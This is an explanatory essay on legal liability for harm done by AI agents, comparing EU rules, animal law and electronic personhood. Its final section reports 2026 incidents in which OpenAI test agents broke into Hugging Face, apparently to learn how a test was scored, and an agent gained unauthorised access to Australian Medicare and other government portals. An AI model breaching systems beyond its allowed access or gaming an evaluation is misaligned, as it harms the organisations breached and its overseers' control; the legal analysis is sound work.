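The European Commission had also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules. The centre-right answered that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, was enough. The Commission has not revived the proposal, but Italy has adopted some similar rules. Since 30 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, victims there have been able to rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the responsible party's insurer directly.

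| Source of the harm | Who pays | Is fault necessary? | Do foreseeability and control matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (England) | The careless person, or the occupier who let that person in | Usually | Yes, both |
| Animal of a dangerous species (England and Wales) | The keeper | No | No, keeping the animal is enough |
| Any other animal (England and Wales) | The keeper | No, if he knew of the dangerous characteristic; otherwise yes | His knowledge matters, but he need not foresee the accident |
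| Software, under negligence law | The company that used it, its developer, or both | Yes | Yes, both |
| Defective software (EU directive) | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer | No, but there must be a defect | Partly, for example if the company still controls updates |

### Treating AI systems like animals

In 2009 Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed that the law treat robots like animals. Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, compares robots with animals more broadly in *The New Breed* (2021). People have used animals for work for thousands of years and have found ways to deal with the harm animals cause, usually without treating them as moral agents.

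The comparison with animals suits language-model agents in some respects. Like a horse, such an agent can do things nobody told it to do, and its keeper can't fully predict it. The victim of a bolting horse doesn't have to explain what the horse was thinking. The rule about knowledge also fits, since a company that has seen its model get round safeguards in tests is like a keeper who knows that his dog bites. For the most dangerous systems, legislators could borrow from the rules on dangerous wild animals, whose private keepers in Britain need a licence and liability insurance.

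One difficulty in applying animal law to software is deciding which characteristics are normal. People have known for centuries what horses are like, but a new model may behave differently from one released six months earlier. Keepers of ordinary animals also often escape strict liability for a first bite because they had no warning. That is tolerable when one dog bites one person, but a fault in a model may appear in thousands of copies on the same day.

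It is also unclear who would count as the software's keeper. The customer chooses the task and the tools, but the developer can alter every copy of its model overnight, whereas a breeder can't change a dog's temperament after selling it. A rule that made only the customer pay would exempt the company best able to prevent the harm. The law of animals also offers little guidance on harm done through words and money, because animals can't be given tasks such as managing a bank account.

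Strict liability for the most dangerous AI systems may well be a good idea, but comparing them with animals adds little to the case for it. The better argument is that whoever runs something dangerous for profit, whether an AI system or a reservoir, can take precautions and buy insurance more easily than the strangers it might harm.

### Making the system a legal person

A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River one in 2017. Nobody had to show that the river acts, so making a program a legal person would not show that it is an agent.

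In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. The following year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems didn't need legal personality. In 2024 Utah prohibited its public bodies from recognising AI systems as legal persons.

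Supporters of electronic personhood argue that a victim could sue the system itself, which would have its own insurance or fund, instead of working out which of several companies was at fault. The law already allows something similar with ships, which a creditor can have a court seize and sell without first finding the owner. And if companies can be legal persons without being conscious, a lack of consciousness can't be a decisive objection to electronic persons.

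The main objection to electronic personhood is that a program has no money unless somebody gives it some. A company could assign its riskiest work to an electronic person with a small fund, leaving victims with nothing when the fund ran out. Michael Duffy, a legal scholar quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, warns against ideas that would let those who profit from AI avoid liability for the harm it does. The defendant would also be hard to identify. If one of a thousand copies of a program caused the damage, a court would have to decide whether the defendant was that copy, all of them or the file of weights.

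Until 1846, English law let the Crown claim as a "deodand" any object or animal that had caused a person's death. Juries applied this rule to carts, horses and eventually railway engines, but in practice the owner bore the loss. Owners would also bear the cost of a fund for an electronic person, and the law can require such a fund without making software a legal person. Compulsory motor insurance already pays accident victims, although cars are not legal persons.

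If AI systems turned out to have interests, protecting those interests might be a different reason to grant them legal personhood. It would not follow that they should be the ones to pay for the harm they do.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare

After two incidents in 2026, officials investigated the companies whose AI agents were involved. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, and the European Commission is investigating both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic over break-ins by their agents, according to Stanciuc.

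The other break-in happened earlier but became known later. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

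Prime Minister Anthony Albanese took the matter up with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "our models took actions we did not intend". This attributes the actions to the models, much as Air Canada was said to have done with its chatbot, but OpenAI did not claim that the models were responsible.

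OpenAI's clearest admission was that it had been too slow to tell anyone. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. He said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first. OpenAI also apologised publicly to Australians, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then it had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five Australian government websites.

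Documents that the government released on 23 November gave details of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Officials saw the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September, so the government was responsible for some of the delay.

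It is harder to say whether anyone broke the law. Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions" about that, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and the government set up a taskforce to examine it. Under one offence in Australia's Criminal Code, a person is guilty only if they intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI might not be guilty if its staff neither intended nor knew about the access, and the agent can't be guilty because it isn't a person in law. Criminal law usually depends on someone's state of mind, so it can't ignore the agent as easily as a rule about compensation can.

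The new European rules on products would not have helped either victim, even if they had already applied and the incident had happened in Europe. They compensate only human beings, not organisations such as Hugging Face or a government agency, and they exempt a company that has not put the product on the market or into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses harm during testing as one of the issues in the debate over new liability rules. English judges would be unlikely to extend Blackburn's rule to software, because they apply it only to things that escape from land. The rule otherwise seems a better fit than the European ones, since OpenAI was keeping something for its own purposes that was likely to do mischief if it got out.

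These rules also depend on the victim learning of the harm. Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it. The Australian government is considering requiring companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI said it would welcome that. The government also plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.
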